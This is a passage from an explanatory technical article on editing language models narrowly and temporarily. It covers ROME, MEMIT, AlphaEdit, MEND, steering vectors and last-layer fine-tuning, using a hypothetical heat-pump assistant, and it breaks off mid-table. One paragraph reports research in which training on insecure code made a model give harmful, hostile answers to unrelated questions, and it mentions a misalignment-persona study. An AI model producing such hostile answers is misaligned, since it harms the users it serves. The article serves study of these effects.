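# Targeted model editing and last-layer fine-tuning for narrow, temporary changes to foundation models

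## What is a narrow, temporary change to a model, and what are the options?

Foundation models, such as the language models behind chat assistants, are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Training one takes a lot of time and computing power, so a developer who finds a single fault in a finished model usually wants to correct it without changing anything else. The developer can compute new values for a few of the model's weights, add a stored vector while the model runs, or train only the last layer on sample inputs and outputs.

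In a hypothetical case, a maker of heating equipment runs a customer assistant on a language model whose weights it holds. The assistant tells people that the Tern 2 heat pump has a two-year warranty, but the correct term is five years. It also uses the phrase "rest assured" in answers on every subject, and customers have begun to complain. The next full training run is seven months away.

Both faults have real counterparts. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that still assigns a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a counterpart for the phrase, describing how ChatGPT models came to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to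 a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but by then it had already started training GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, as a stopgap. Such stopgaps are needed even when releases are frequent, because a correction that arrives after a training run has begun can miss that run.

### What there is to change inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a running vector of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the rule in one line:

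$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of that layer's attention, and $f_i^{l}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network inside the layer.

Attention moves information between tokens. At each position it uses the vectors of that token and the ones before it, while the MLP works on one position at a time (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). In its simplest form, the MLP is two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them, $f = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$. The up-projection $W_{\text{up}}$ widens the vector, and the down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ returns it to the width of the residual stream. Each row of $W_{\text{down}}$ produces one coordinate of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

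The output layer, also called the unembedding matrix $W_U$, comes after the last layer. It has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by the final vector $h$ gives one score (a logit) per token, $z = W_U h$. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. When a customer asks about the Tern 2 warranty and the model reaches the number in its answer, "two" has a higher score than "five". Any repair that acts inside the model has to reverse that order.

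A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every user and prompt until someone changes them. Activations, such as the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes afresh from each prompt. A change to the weights therefore persists in the stored file, while a change to the activations lasts only as long as the serving software keeps making it.

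### Narrow and temporary are separate properties

Whether a change is narrow depends on which inputs and behaviours it alters. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) states this formally. Let $x_e$ be the prompt to correct and $y_e$ the wanted answer. The inputs whose answers should change form the editing scope $I(x_e, y_e)$, and all other inputs form $O(x_e, y_e)$. An ideal edit turns the model $f_\theta$ into a model $f_{\theta_e}$ that gives the answer $y_e$ to every input in the scope and answers every other input $x$ as the original did, so that $f_{\theta_e}(x) = f_\theta(x)$.

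Researchers measure how close a real edit comes with scores for reliability (the requested prompts), generalization (rephrasings of them) and locality (unrelated prompts).

The definition fits the warranty fact well, because its scope is the set of questions about one product's warranty, however a customer words them. The phrase "rest assured" is harder because it can appear in any answer, so its scope is a manner of writing and can't be given as a list of prompts. It also has exceptions, since the assistant should keep the phrase when a customer asks it to proofread a letter that contains it. OpenAI had the same difficulty when it searched GPT-5.5's training data for other animals that might be part of the tic. Raccoons and pigeons were, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

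A change to very few weights can have broad effects. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting just one of Mistral-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero cut its score on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, from 80.3% to 25.6%, about chance. Zeroing three weights had the same effect on Llama-3-8B. In five other models, the researchers zeroed the two largest weights they found in the down-projections and saw no effect. However, they chose those weights by size alone, while the destructive weights came from earlier work that looked for spikes in the activations. The five models may therefore have fragile weights elsewhere.

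The strength of a change matters as much as the number of weights changed. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes deliberate damage to eight rows of one down-projection in a 27-billion-parameter model. At the highest strength, the model solved none of 64 problems, while two weaker corruptions of the same rows left it about as accurate as before. Careful edits do far less damage, but they can still lower accuracy. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), leading language models made targeted edits to image classifiers, and accuracy on the full test sets ended 3 to 4 points lower.

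Narrow training data can still produce broad changes. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The resulting model also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. The same training answers did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching purposes, so the effect depended on the context of the examples as well as their content.

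Shrinking the trained part may not keep the change narrow. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-32B, broad misbehaviour fell as the trained add-on got larger. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from a single random seed and the 14B and 7B versions showed no such trend.

Even a change that leaves the weights alone can have wide effects. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to make its coding tool, Claude Code, less wordy by adding an instruction to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then found that the instruction lowered the score on one test by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it four days after release, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

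That episode was a broad change that was properly temporary. "Temporary" describes how long a change lasts and what ends it, which can be a date, a new model version, or a person assigned to remove it. In a deployed product, someone has to remember to remove the change. Removal is trivial in research because, as Yao and colleagues note, the default test procedure makes one edit, scores the model and rolls the edit back before trying the next.

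Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a temporary fix that hid a deeper bug. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, so they patched the code that picks tokens, leaving the model itself unchanged. They removed the patch in August 2025, when they believed they had fixed the root cause, and the deeper bug began to affect users. Removing a temporary change can cause problems because the surrounding system may have come to depend on it.

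The heating company's two repairs need to be both narrow and temporary, and a change can have one property without the other. A targeted edit to the warranty fact could be perfectly narrow but remain in the weights for years, even after the company shortens the warranty to three years.

### The options, by what they touch

The options run from text outside the model to every weight inside it.

| Option | What it touches | In the heat-pump case | What ends it |
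|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or output filter | Text before or after the model | An instruction gives the five-year term; a filter deletes "rest assured" | Deleting the line or rule |
| Retrieved text | Text that software adds to matching prompts | The warranty page accompanies each warranty question | Withdrawing the page or switching off retrieval |
| Steering vector | Activations, during use | A stored vector shifts answers away from the unwanted manner | No longer adding the vector |
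| Targeted edit | A few chosen weights | A computed update changes the term linked to "Tern 2" | Restoring the old weights |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | The output matrix | Sample answers train in the right term and a plainer style | Restoring the old matrix |
| Removable adapter | Small added matrices beside frozen weights | The same samples train the adapter | Unloading the adapter |
| Full retraining | All weights | Corrected data goes into the next run | Going back to an older version |

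Many developers will naturally start with the options in the upper rows, which may be the only ones available to anyone who rents a model without access to its internals. These options have limits. A filter can catch "rest assured" every time, but it will also remove the phrase from the customer's letter. A simple filter also can't distinguish a wrong "two years" from a correct one about another pump.

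Supplying the correct fact as text can change the model's answers to unrelated questions. Yao and colleagues tested IKE, a method that puts the new fact and some demonstrations into the prompt. On one set of invented facts, the model GPT-J gave the requested answer 99.6% of the time, but its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same in only 35.6% of cases. IKE also adds its text to unrelated prompts, which a well-built retrieval system would try to avoid, so the result shows the risk of careless insertion more than a flaw in retrieval.

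A learned prefix is an option between a written prompt and a steering vector. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for safety faults that turn up between major releases. The developer trains 50 vectors that go before the user's text as if they were tokens, and keeps the model's own weights frozen. In Llama-2-7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the prefix has about 205,000, or 0.003% of the model. Arif and colleagues call this prefix a patch, but other researchers use the word for additions to activations or weights, so "patch vector" is ambiguous unless the writer says where the vector goes.

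An adapter is larger but still small. The common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $\Delta W = BA$ from two thin matrices. The adapters that Subramanian and colleagues trained for OLMo-1B had 0.16% as many parameters as the model. The developer can unload the correction as long as it stays in a separate file. If the developer merges it into $W$, the weights change, and going back requires the original copy.

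The table leaves out who may approve each change and under what legal duties, which can decide the matter before any engineering does.

### Three things called the "last layer"

Advice to "just fine-tune the last layer" is ambiguous, because the literature uses the term for at least three different parts of a model.

In its strictest use, "last layer" means only the output matrix. This use comes from transfer learning, where a developer takes the features of a pre-trained model as they are and trains only the last one or few layers for a new task (*AutoFreeze*, 2021). In an image classifier, the last layer is a single matrix that turns features into class scores, and "last-layer retraining" usually means training that matrix. The equivalent in a language model is $W_U$. *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the effect of this matrix without training anything. It finds a few directions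 in the final vector that separate good answers from bad ones and collects them as the columns of a matrix $V$. At chosen steps, the model behaves as if its output matrix were $W_U(I - \alpha VV^{\top})$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, while the stored matrix stays the same.

Other work uses "last layer" to mean the last transformer block, including its attention and MLP. *Exploring and Evaluating Personalized Models for Code Generation* (2022) trains only that block to adapt a model to one software project, because full fine-tuning had changed that block's weights more than any other's. A related option is to train several final layers. In *What Would Elsa Do?*, Lee, Tang and Lin (2019) found that training the last quarter of the layers in BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, was enough for 90% of the original quality. Their tasks were whole skills such as judging sentiment, so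 the 90% figure doesn't predict how well the method would correct one warranty.

The third use is a single module in some late layer. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 160 different locations in LLaMA3-8B, one at a time, covering five choices of module in each of 32 layers. The model could learn the 1,000 new facts at almost every location, but the locations differed in how well the facts carried over to rephrased questions and in how much general ability survived. The team chose the down-projection of layer 22 for LLaMA3-8B, the whole of layer 23 for Mistral-7B, and the down-projection of layer 6, an early layer, for Qwen2.5-7B. They did not test the output matrix, so although the study is often relevant to "late-layer" tuning, it gives no evidence about last-layer fine-tuning in the strict sense.

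Results for one of these parts do not carry over to another because the parts can do different things. Training $W_U$ leaves the final vector $h$ for a given text unchanged and affects only how the model turns $h$ into scores. If $h$ is nearly the same for the Tern 2 and for the cheaper product in the same line, whose warranty is two years, no modest change to $W_U$ will make the model answer differently for the two. Training the last block can change $h$, since the block's attention can draw on the product name again. A new down-projection in layer 22 of 32 alters the residual stream earlier, and later layers can amplify or cancel the change.

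The names of these methods also don't indicate how large a part of the model they change. LLaMA3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its output matrix has about 525 million weights. This is more than twice as many as a whole transformer block (218 million) and about nine times as many as one down-projection (59 million).

Some models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so training the output matrix also changes how the model represents every incoming token. *Improving Low Compute Language Modeling with In-Domain Embedding Initialisation* (2020) keeps the two matrices separate, and its experiments suggest that they serve different purposes.

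The same method applied in nominally the same place can behave differently across architectures. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, T-Patcher, which adds one neuron per mistake to the last MLP, produced the requested answer for 97% of edits to GPT-J and 31% of edits to T5-XL on the same question set. They attribute the difference to T5's separate encoder, which processes the question before the patched decoder produces an answer and may still hold the old fact.

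## How does a weight edit change one association?

Most targeted edits to language models rewrite the down-projection of an MLP block. The usual editing methods treat this matrix as a memory. The vector that enters it is a key, which identifies the subject of the text, and the vector that comes out is a value, which carries what the model recalls about that subject into the residual stream. With $W$ for the down-projection,

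$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad v = Wk.$$

In LLaMA3-8B, a key has 14,336 numbers and a value has 4,096. Suppose the key for "Tern 2" produces a value that later makes "two" the most likely answer to a warranty question. An edit has to make that key produce a different value while leaving the values for all other keys nearly unchanged.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) turned this picture into a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Tern 2", "has a warranty of" and "two years", and replaces the object. This suits the heating company's warranty fault but not the phrase "rest assured", which has no subject and so no key to look up.

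### ROME step by step

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the researchers leave the model unchanged and record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which makes the model much less likely to answer "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one recorded activation, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information about the answer.

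The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5% across 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token in ten neighbouring layers together brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and they edited layer 18.

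An earlier token in a name can matter more than the last one. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the trace showed that "Mitsubishi" mattered most and "Electric" mattered little. In a name like "Tern 2", the last token may be just "2", which can serve as a key only after attention has added information from the previous token, "Tern".

**Computing the key.** ROME runs texts that end in the subject's name through the model and reads off the vector that enters $W$ at the last token. The vector depends somewhat on the preceding words, so the method averages it over a small set of random prefixes $x_j$:

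$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

None of these texts mentions a warranty. The key stands for the pump and contains nothing about the relation, which turns out to matter.

**Optimising the value.** All weights stay frozen in this step. ROME replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a free vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, to minimise

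$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] + D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\right).$$

Here $P_z$ is the model with $z$ in place, $p$ is the warranty prompt and $o^*$ is the new answer, "five years". The second term penalizes changes in the model's predictions on a prompt $p'$ of the form "Tern 2 is a", so that the model still describes the Tern 2 as a heat pump. The best $z$ becomes the new value $v_*$.

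ROME then inserts the pair by computing a new matrix $W'$ for which $W'k_* = v_*$. The whole edit took about two seconds on one GPU for GPT-2 XL.

### The update, and what the covariance protects

Many matrices satisfy $W'k_* = v_*$, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs what the layer already does. Let the columns of $K$ be keys the layer already handles and the columns of $V$ their values. Assume that training has made $W$ the least-squares fit between them, which means that

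$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}.$$

The new matrix should minimise the same squared error, $\|W'K - V\|^2$, subject to $W'k_* = v_*$. Handling the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$, gives

$$W'KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}.$$

Subtract the first equation from the second and write $C = KK^{\top}$. This leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Since $C$ is symmetric, and assuming it has an inverse,

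$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}.$$

Putting this into $W'k_* = v_*$ fixes the multiplier:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the wanted value and the present one. The update is a column times a row, so it has rank one, and it can move the layer's output only along the direction of that gap. For any other key $k$ the output moves by

$$W'k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

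The fraction is 1 for $k_*$ itself and 0 for any key that has no overlap with $k_*$, as measured using $C^{-1}$.

$C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, up to a constant. Nobody has the full set of keys a model formed in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 key vectors collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. They sampled from all tokens in the text, most of which are not names. Of all the updates that install the new pair, ROME's causes the smallest total squared change in output over this sample. Minimising this total helps preserve the layer's average behaviour on ordinary text, but it doesn't guarantee that any single fact is preserved. A key that rarely turns up on Wikipedia, such as one for a little-known heat pump, adds almost nothing to the total.

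A two-dimensional case shows the leakage. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, with $k_* = (1,0)$ and $v_* = (1,1)$. The present value is $Wk_* = (1,0)$, so the gap is $(0,1)$. The denominator is 1, which makes $\Lambda = (0,1)$, and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The update adds 1 to a single entry. The key $(1,0)$ now produces $(1,1)$, as requested, and $(0,1)$ still produces $(0,1)$. The key $(0.8, 0.6)$ used to produce itself and now produces $(0.8, 1.4)$. Its output moves by 0.8 along the second axis because the key's overlap with $(1,0)$ is 0.8. If $(1,0)$ stands for the Tern 2 and $(0.8, 0.6)$ for the cheaper pump in the same line, the cheaper pump receives most of the correction meant for the Tern 2. Whether its answer also changes to "five years" depends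 on how strongly the model favored "two" before the edit.

A different $C$ moves the leakage elsewhere. Suppose the sample contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ once each and $(0.8, 0.6)$ three times, so that

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2.92&1.44\\1.44&2.08\end{pmatrix}.$$

The same request now moves $(0.8, 0.6)$ by only 0.38, but it moves $(0,1)$, which the first update did not change, by $-0.69$. This update protects the common key by changing the rare one more, and the total squared change over the five keys falls from 2.92 to 1.92.

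ROME's edits also work in only one direction. "The Tern 2 has a five-year warranty" and "the pump with the five-year warranty is the Tern 2" start from different keys, and Meng and colleagues note that changing both takes two edits.

### Many facts at once: MEMIT

ROME edits one fact at a time, and MEMIT extends the method to thousands. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) tested MEMIT with up to 10,000 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

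MEMIT drops the exact constraint and puts the new pairs into the same least-squares sum as the old ones. Let $K_1$ hold the new keys, $V_1$ the wanted values and $R = V_1 - WK_1$ the gaps between wanted and present values. Solving for the change $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[kk^{\top}\right].$$

$\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets how much weight the old keys get relative to the new ones. For a single fact, the update has the same direction as ROME's but is smaller. It moves the value for $k_*$ only a fraction $a/(1+a)$ of the way to its target, where $a = k_*^{\top}C_0^{-1}k_*$. In the first two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, $a$ is 1 and the new value stops halfway, at $(1, 0.5)$.

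The other change is to spread the update over several layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT first optimises the vector that the residual stream should hold after layer 8. It then edits the layers from the bottom up. The edit to layer 3 is meant to close one sixth of the distance to that target, the edit to layer 4 one fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 takes the remainder. MEMIT recomputes the keys after editing each layer because the edit alters the input to the next one. Spreading the update keeps the change to each matrix small, which earlier work had linked to fewer unwanted effects. The requests in a batch must not contradict each other, so they can't give the Tern 2 two different warranty terms.

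### Protecting chosen keys: AlphaEdit

In MEMIT, fitting the new facts competes with preserving the old ones. AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, takes preservation out of that competition. It allows only updates that have no effect on a chosen set of preserved keys, the columns of $K_0$. The method finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ whose eigenvalues are zero, collects them as the columns of a matrix $\hat{U}$, and forms the projection $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$. These directions make up the null space of the preserved keys, so $PK_0 = 0$, and for any $\Delta$

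$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The resulting update is MEMIT's formula with the projection in place of the old keys' covariance. With $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits, the two are

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK_1^{\top}\left(K_pK_p^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top} + K_0K_0^{\top}\right)^{-1},$$

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\right)^{-1}.$$

The projection $P$ protects the preserved keys, while only a penalty discourages the update from disturbing earlier edits. $P$ does not depend on the facts to be edited, so a developer computes it once per layer.

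The projection allows an edit only in directions that the preserved keys leave free. If the two-dimensional example must preserve $(0.8, 0.6)$, the only free direction is $(0.6, -0.8)$, and the edit can use only the part of $(1,0)$ that lies along it. Preserving $(0,1)$ as well leaves no free direction, so no edit is possible. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and with that many keys hardly any eigenvalue is exactly zero. They therefore treat every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. The proof covers only an exact null space, so in practice the outputs for preserved keys can still change a little.

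Keys outside the sample have no such protection. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B and reproduced the original scores for the edited facts, their rephrasings and similar subjects. The scores for generated text were lower than in the original, and the researchers could not tell whether the editing or the published code caused this. The new answer became more probable than the old one for 99% of the edits, but on prompts about similar subjects that should not have changed, the score fell from 89% to 69%, much as Fang and colleagues had reported. The protection also weakens as edits accumulate, with a sharp decline by 5,000 edits.

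The algebra also assumes that the output of $W$ is added directly to the residual stream. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output first, and in that model the new answer became more likely than the old one in only 45% of edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the rescaling is responsible, which is plausible, but they did not isolate its effect. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but in their set-up the unedited Phi-3 barely distinguished true answers from false ones, so that result is weak evidence about the method. A developer with a newer model would need to check what sits between the down-projection and the residual stream before relying on these formulas.

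### Learning the update: MEND

MEND, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, uses neither causal tracing nor a covariance matrix. It trains small editor networks to turn an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a better update. For one token, the gradient for a weight matrix is already a rank-one matrix, $\delta u^{\top}$, where $u$ is the vector that enters the matrix and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. An editor network takes $u$ and $\delta$ and returns altered versions of both, and the edit is

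$$W' = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\,\tilde{u}^{\top},$$

summed over tokens, with a learned step size $\alpha$. Working on the two vectors keeps the editor small. A network that took in the whole gradient of a $d \times d$ matrix would need $d^2$ inputs, and this one needs $2d$.

The editor trains on trial edits, using a loss with two parts. One part is low when the edited model gives the new answer to a rephrased prompt, and the other is low when its predictions on an unrelated prompt match the original model's. MEND therefore learns generalization and locality from examples, whereas ROME relies on algebra for both. Training takes less than a day on one GPU, even for models above 10 billion parameters, and each edit then takes roughly a tenth of a second.

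The editor is tuned to the weights it was trained on. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that MEND gets worse as successive edits move the model away from those weights, until it can no longer edit at all. A successor, MALMEN, can insert thousands of facts at once.

### Does the edit have to go where the fact is?

ROME and MEMIT are based on the premise that a developer should find where a model stores a fact and edit there. As evidence, Meng and colleagues tried ROME at each combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits generalised best in the middle layers at the last subject token, where the causal traces were also strongest.

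That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the link holds fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited each at nine layers. If the link holds, an edit at layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing places near layer 6. The correlation between tracing results and edit success at that layer was slightly negative, at $-0.13$, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and ROME could still overwrite facts by editing layer 6.

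The main measure needs some care because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored rephrased prompts and neighbouring subjects, and when they tried a second dataset, GPT-2 XL and another way of locating facts. They also made the editing task more like tracing, in some versions by erasing or strengthening a fact. In the closest match, they trained the model to give the true answer even when noise obscured the subject. Tracing predicted editing success best there, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

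Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition from one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. They find this puzzling, because transformers usually break when their layers are reordered. They still consider tracing useful because it helped identify the last subject token as a good place to edit, and ROME does work better there on average. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

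One reply is that tracing is too coarse. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, score individual neurons, which are single entries of the key. A neuron's score for an answer token is its activation times the amount by which its output raises that token's logit. Their method, FiNE, edits only the output weights of the top-scoring neurons. After FiNE edited GPT-J, answers to other questions about the same subject were unchanged 84.2% of the time, compared with 37.4% for ROME and 53.2% for MEMIT.

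The weakness that Pan and colleagues found in ROME and MEMIT persists in newer models. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to edit three models, the newest of which was Qwen3.5-9B. When asked a different question about the edited subject, the models favoured the newly inserted answer over the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. When asked the same question about a different subject, they did so in 18% to 21% of cases, not far above the 10% to 16% for the unedited models. The heating company's model might therefore answer "five years" when a customer asks how loud the Tern 2 is.

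An edit can affect other questions about the same subject even if the layer is right, because the key comes from texts that end in the subject's name. The new value therefore appears whenever the name does. Ye and colleagues similarly argue that the same update fits both the intended rule, "change this subject's warranty", and the cruder rule, "say five years whenever this subject comes up". FiNE reads its neurons at the end of the full prompt, after the relation, and uses a different loss. These differences may explain its better locality as much as finer localisation does.

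A more basic doubt is whether a successful edit shows where a model stores a fact. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had picked out 16 heads as the place where the model represents truth, and adding a simple steering vector at those heads worked far better than at random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads often did as well as the chosen 16, and both came close to fine-tuning the output matrices of all the heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time. Five of these matched the full fine-tuning, though none of the five had stood out in the original search. The study covers attention and a broad behaviour, so it doesn't settle where MLPs store facts, but it does mean that FiNE's success is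 weak evidence that the facts are stored in the neurons it edits.

Settings unrelated to an edit's location can also matter more than the location. ROME and MEMIT optimise the new value with a high learning rate of 0.5, which many later methods copied. Ye and colleagues found that this rate pushes the optimised vectors far outside the range the model normally produces. Lowering it to 0.01 fixed the problem in Llama-3.1-8B. With that one change, plain MEMIT beat a version with three added sets of constraints derived from studies of how models recall facts.

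The choice of layer still matters a lot, as Hase and colleagues' figures show. They advise ignoring the trace of the individual fact and using an early-to-middle MLP layer that works well on average. A developer can find that layer by trial, as Yang and colleagues did for fine-tuning. To correct the warranty, the heating company would try the same edit at several layers of its model and keep the one that corrects answers to rephrased questions about the Tern 2's warranty without changing answers about its noise level or about the cheaper pump.

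## How does a patch vector change a behaviour?

A steering vector is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the residual stream (4,096 in LLaMA3-8B). The serving software adds it to the stream at a chosen layer as the model generates text. Unlike ROME, which can't remove the phrase "rest assured" because it has no subject to look up, a steering vector doesn't need a subject. A patch can also be a stored difference between two sets of weights or a learned prefix.

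### Making a steering vector

The usual recipe compares two sets of texts that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. The heating company could take 200 customer questions and write two answers to each, one full of phrases like "rest assured" and one plain. It would run all 400 texts through the model and record the residual stream after one layer, say layer 15, averaged over the tokens of each answer. If $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the recorded vectors for the two answers to question $i$, the steering vector is

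$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{-}.$$

When a customer writes in, the software replaces $h$ with $h + cs$ at that layer, and the later layers compute from the result. A positive $c$ should make the answer more reassuring and a negative $c$ plainer. Developers also choose the token positions at which to add the vector. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes most methods as adding it at a given layer and token position.

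The contrast can also come from the prompt. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues subtracted activations for inputs without an instruction from activations for the same kind of input with one. The resulting vectors could improve four models' adherence to constraints on format, length and the inclusion of particular words. The word-inclusion constraint is fairly close to the heating company's problem.

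Averaging can hide disagreement between the pairs. Suppose three pairs differ, in two dimensions, by $(1, 0.2)$, $(1, -0.2)$ and $(1, 0)$. Their average is $(1, 0)$, which is close to each of them. If they instead differ by $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, every pair shows a clear change, but the average is zero, so there is nothing to add. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in real models. Vectors steered better when the differences in the training pairs pointed in more similar directions, and when the two sets of activations were well separated. The heating company can compute both quantities before steering. An earlier study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), points to a harder problem, which is that developers will want vectors mainly for behaviours that the model doesn't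 normally produce.

### The same push as a bias and as a weight edit

Adding $cs$ to the output of one MLP at every token changes that output from $Wk$ to $Wk + cs$, which is the same as giving the down-projection a bias term $b = cs$. A steering vector is therefore a very restricted change to the model's parameters. It adds the same vector whatever the prompt says, so it would also strip "rest assured" from the letter that a customer wants proofread.

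Changing $W$ itself can't normally produce a constant push, because $W$ acts by multiplying the key. A rank-one update $W' = W + ur^{\top}$ gives

$$W'k = Wk + (r^{\top}k)\,u.$$

This is steering along $u$ with a strength, $r^{\top}k$, that the model computes for each token. ROME's update has this form, with $u = \Lambda$ and $r = C^{-1}k_*$, so the push has full strength for the key "Tern 2" and is weaker for keys that overlap with it less. A constant steering vector is like a ROME update whose strength does not depend on the key. It suits a change of writing style better than a change to a fact, because a constant push towards "five years" would affect every product the company sells.

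Another choice of $r$ makes the strength depend on what the layer was about to write. Let $u$ have length 1 and let $a = u^{\top}Wk$ be the component of the layer's output along $u$. The edit

$$W' = W - \alpha\,uu^{\top}W$$

then gives

$$W'k = Wk - \alpha a\,u,$$

and the component along $u$ changes from $a$ to $(1-\alpha)a$. With $\alpha = 1$ it disappears. With $\alpha = 6$ it becomes $-5a$, so the layer now writes five times as much in the opposite direction. Taking $u = (0, 1)$, three different outputs change as follows.

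| Output before | Constant push of $-2u$ | Edit with $\alpha = 1$ | Edit with $\alpha = 6$ |
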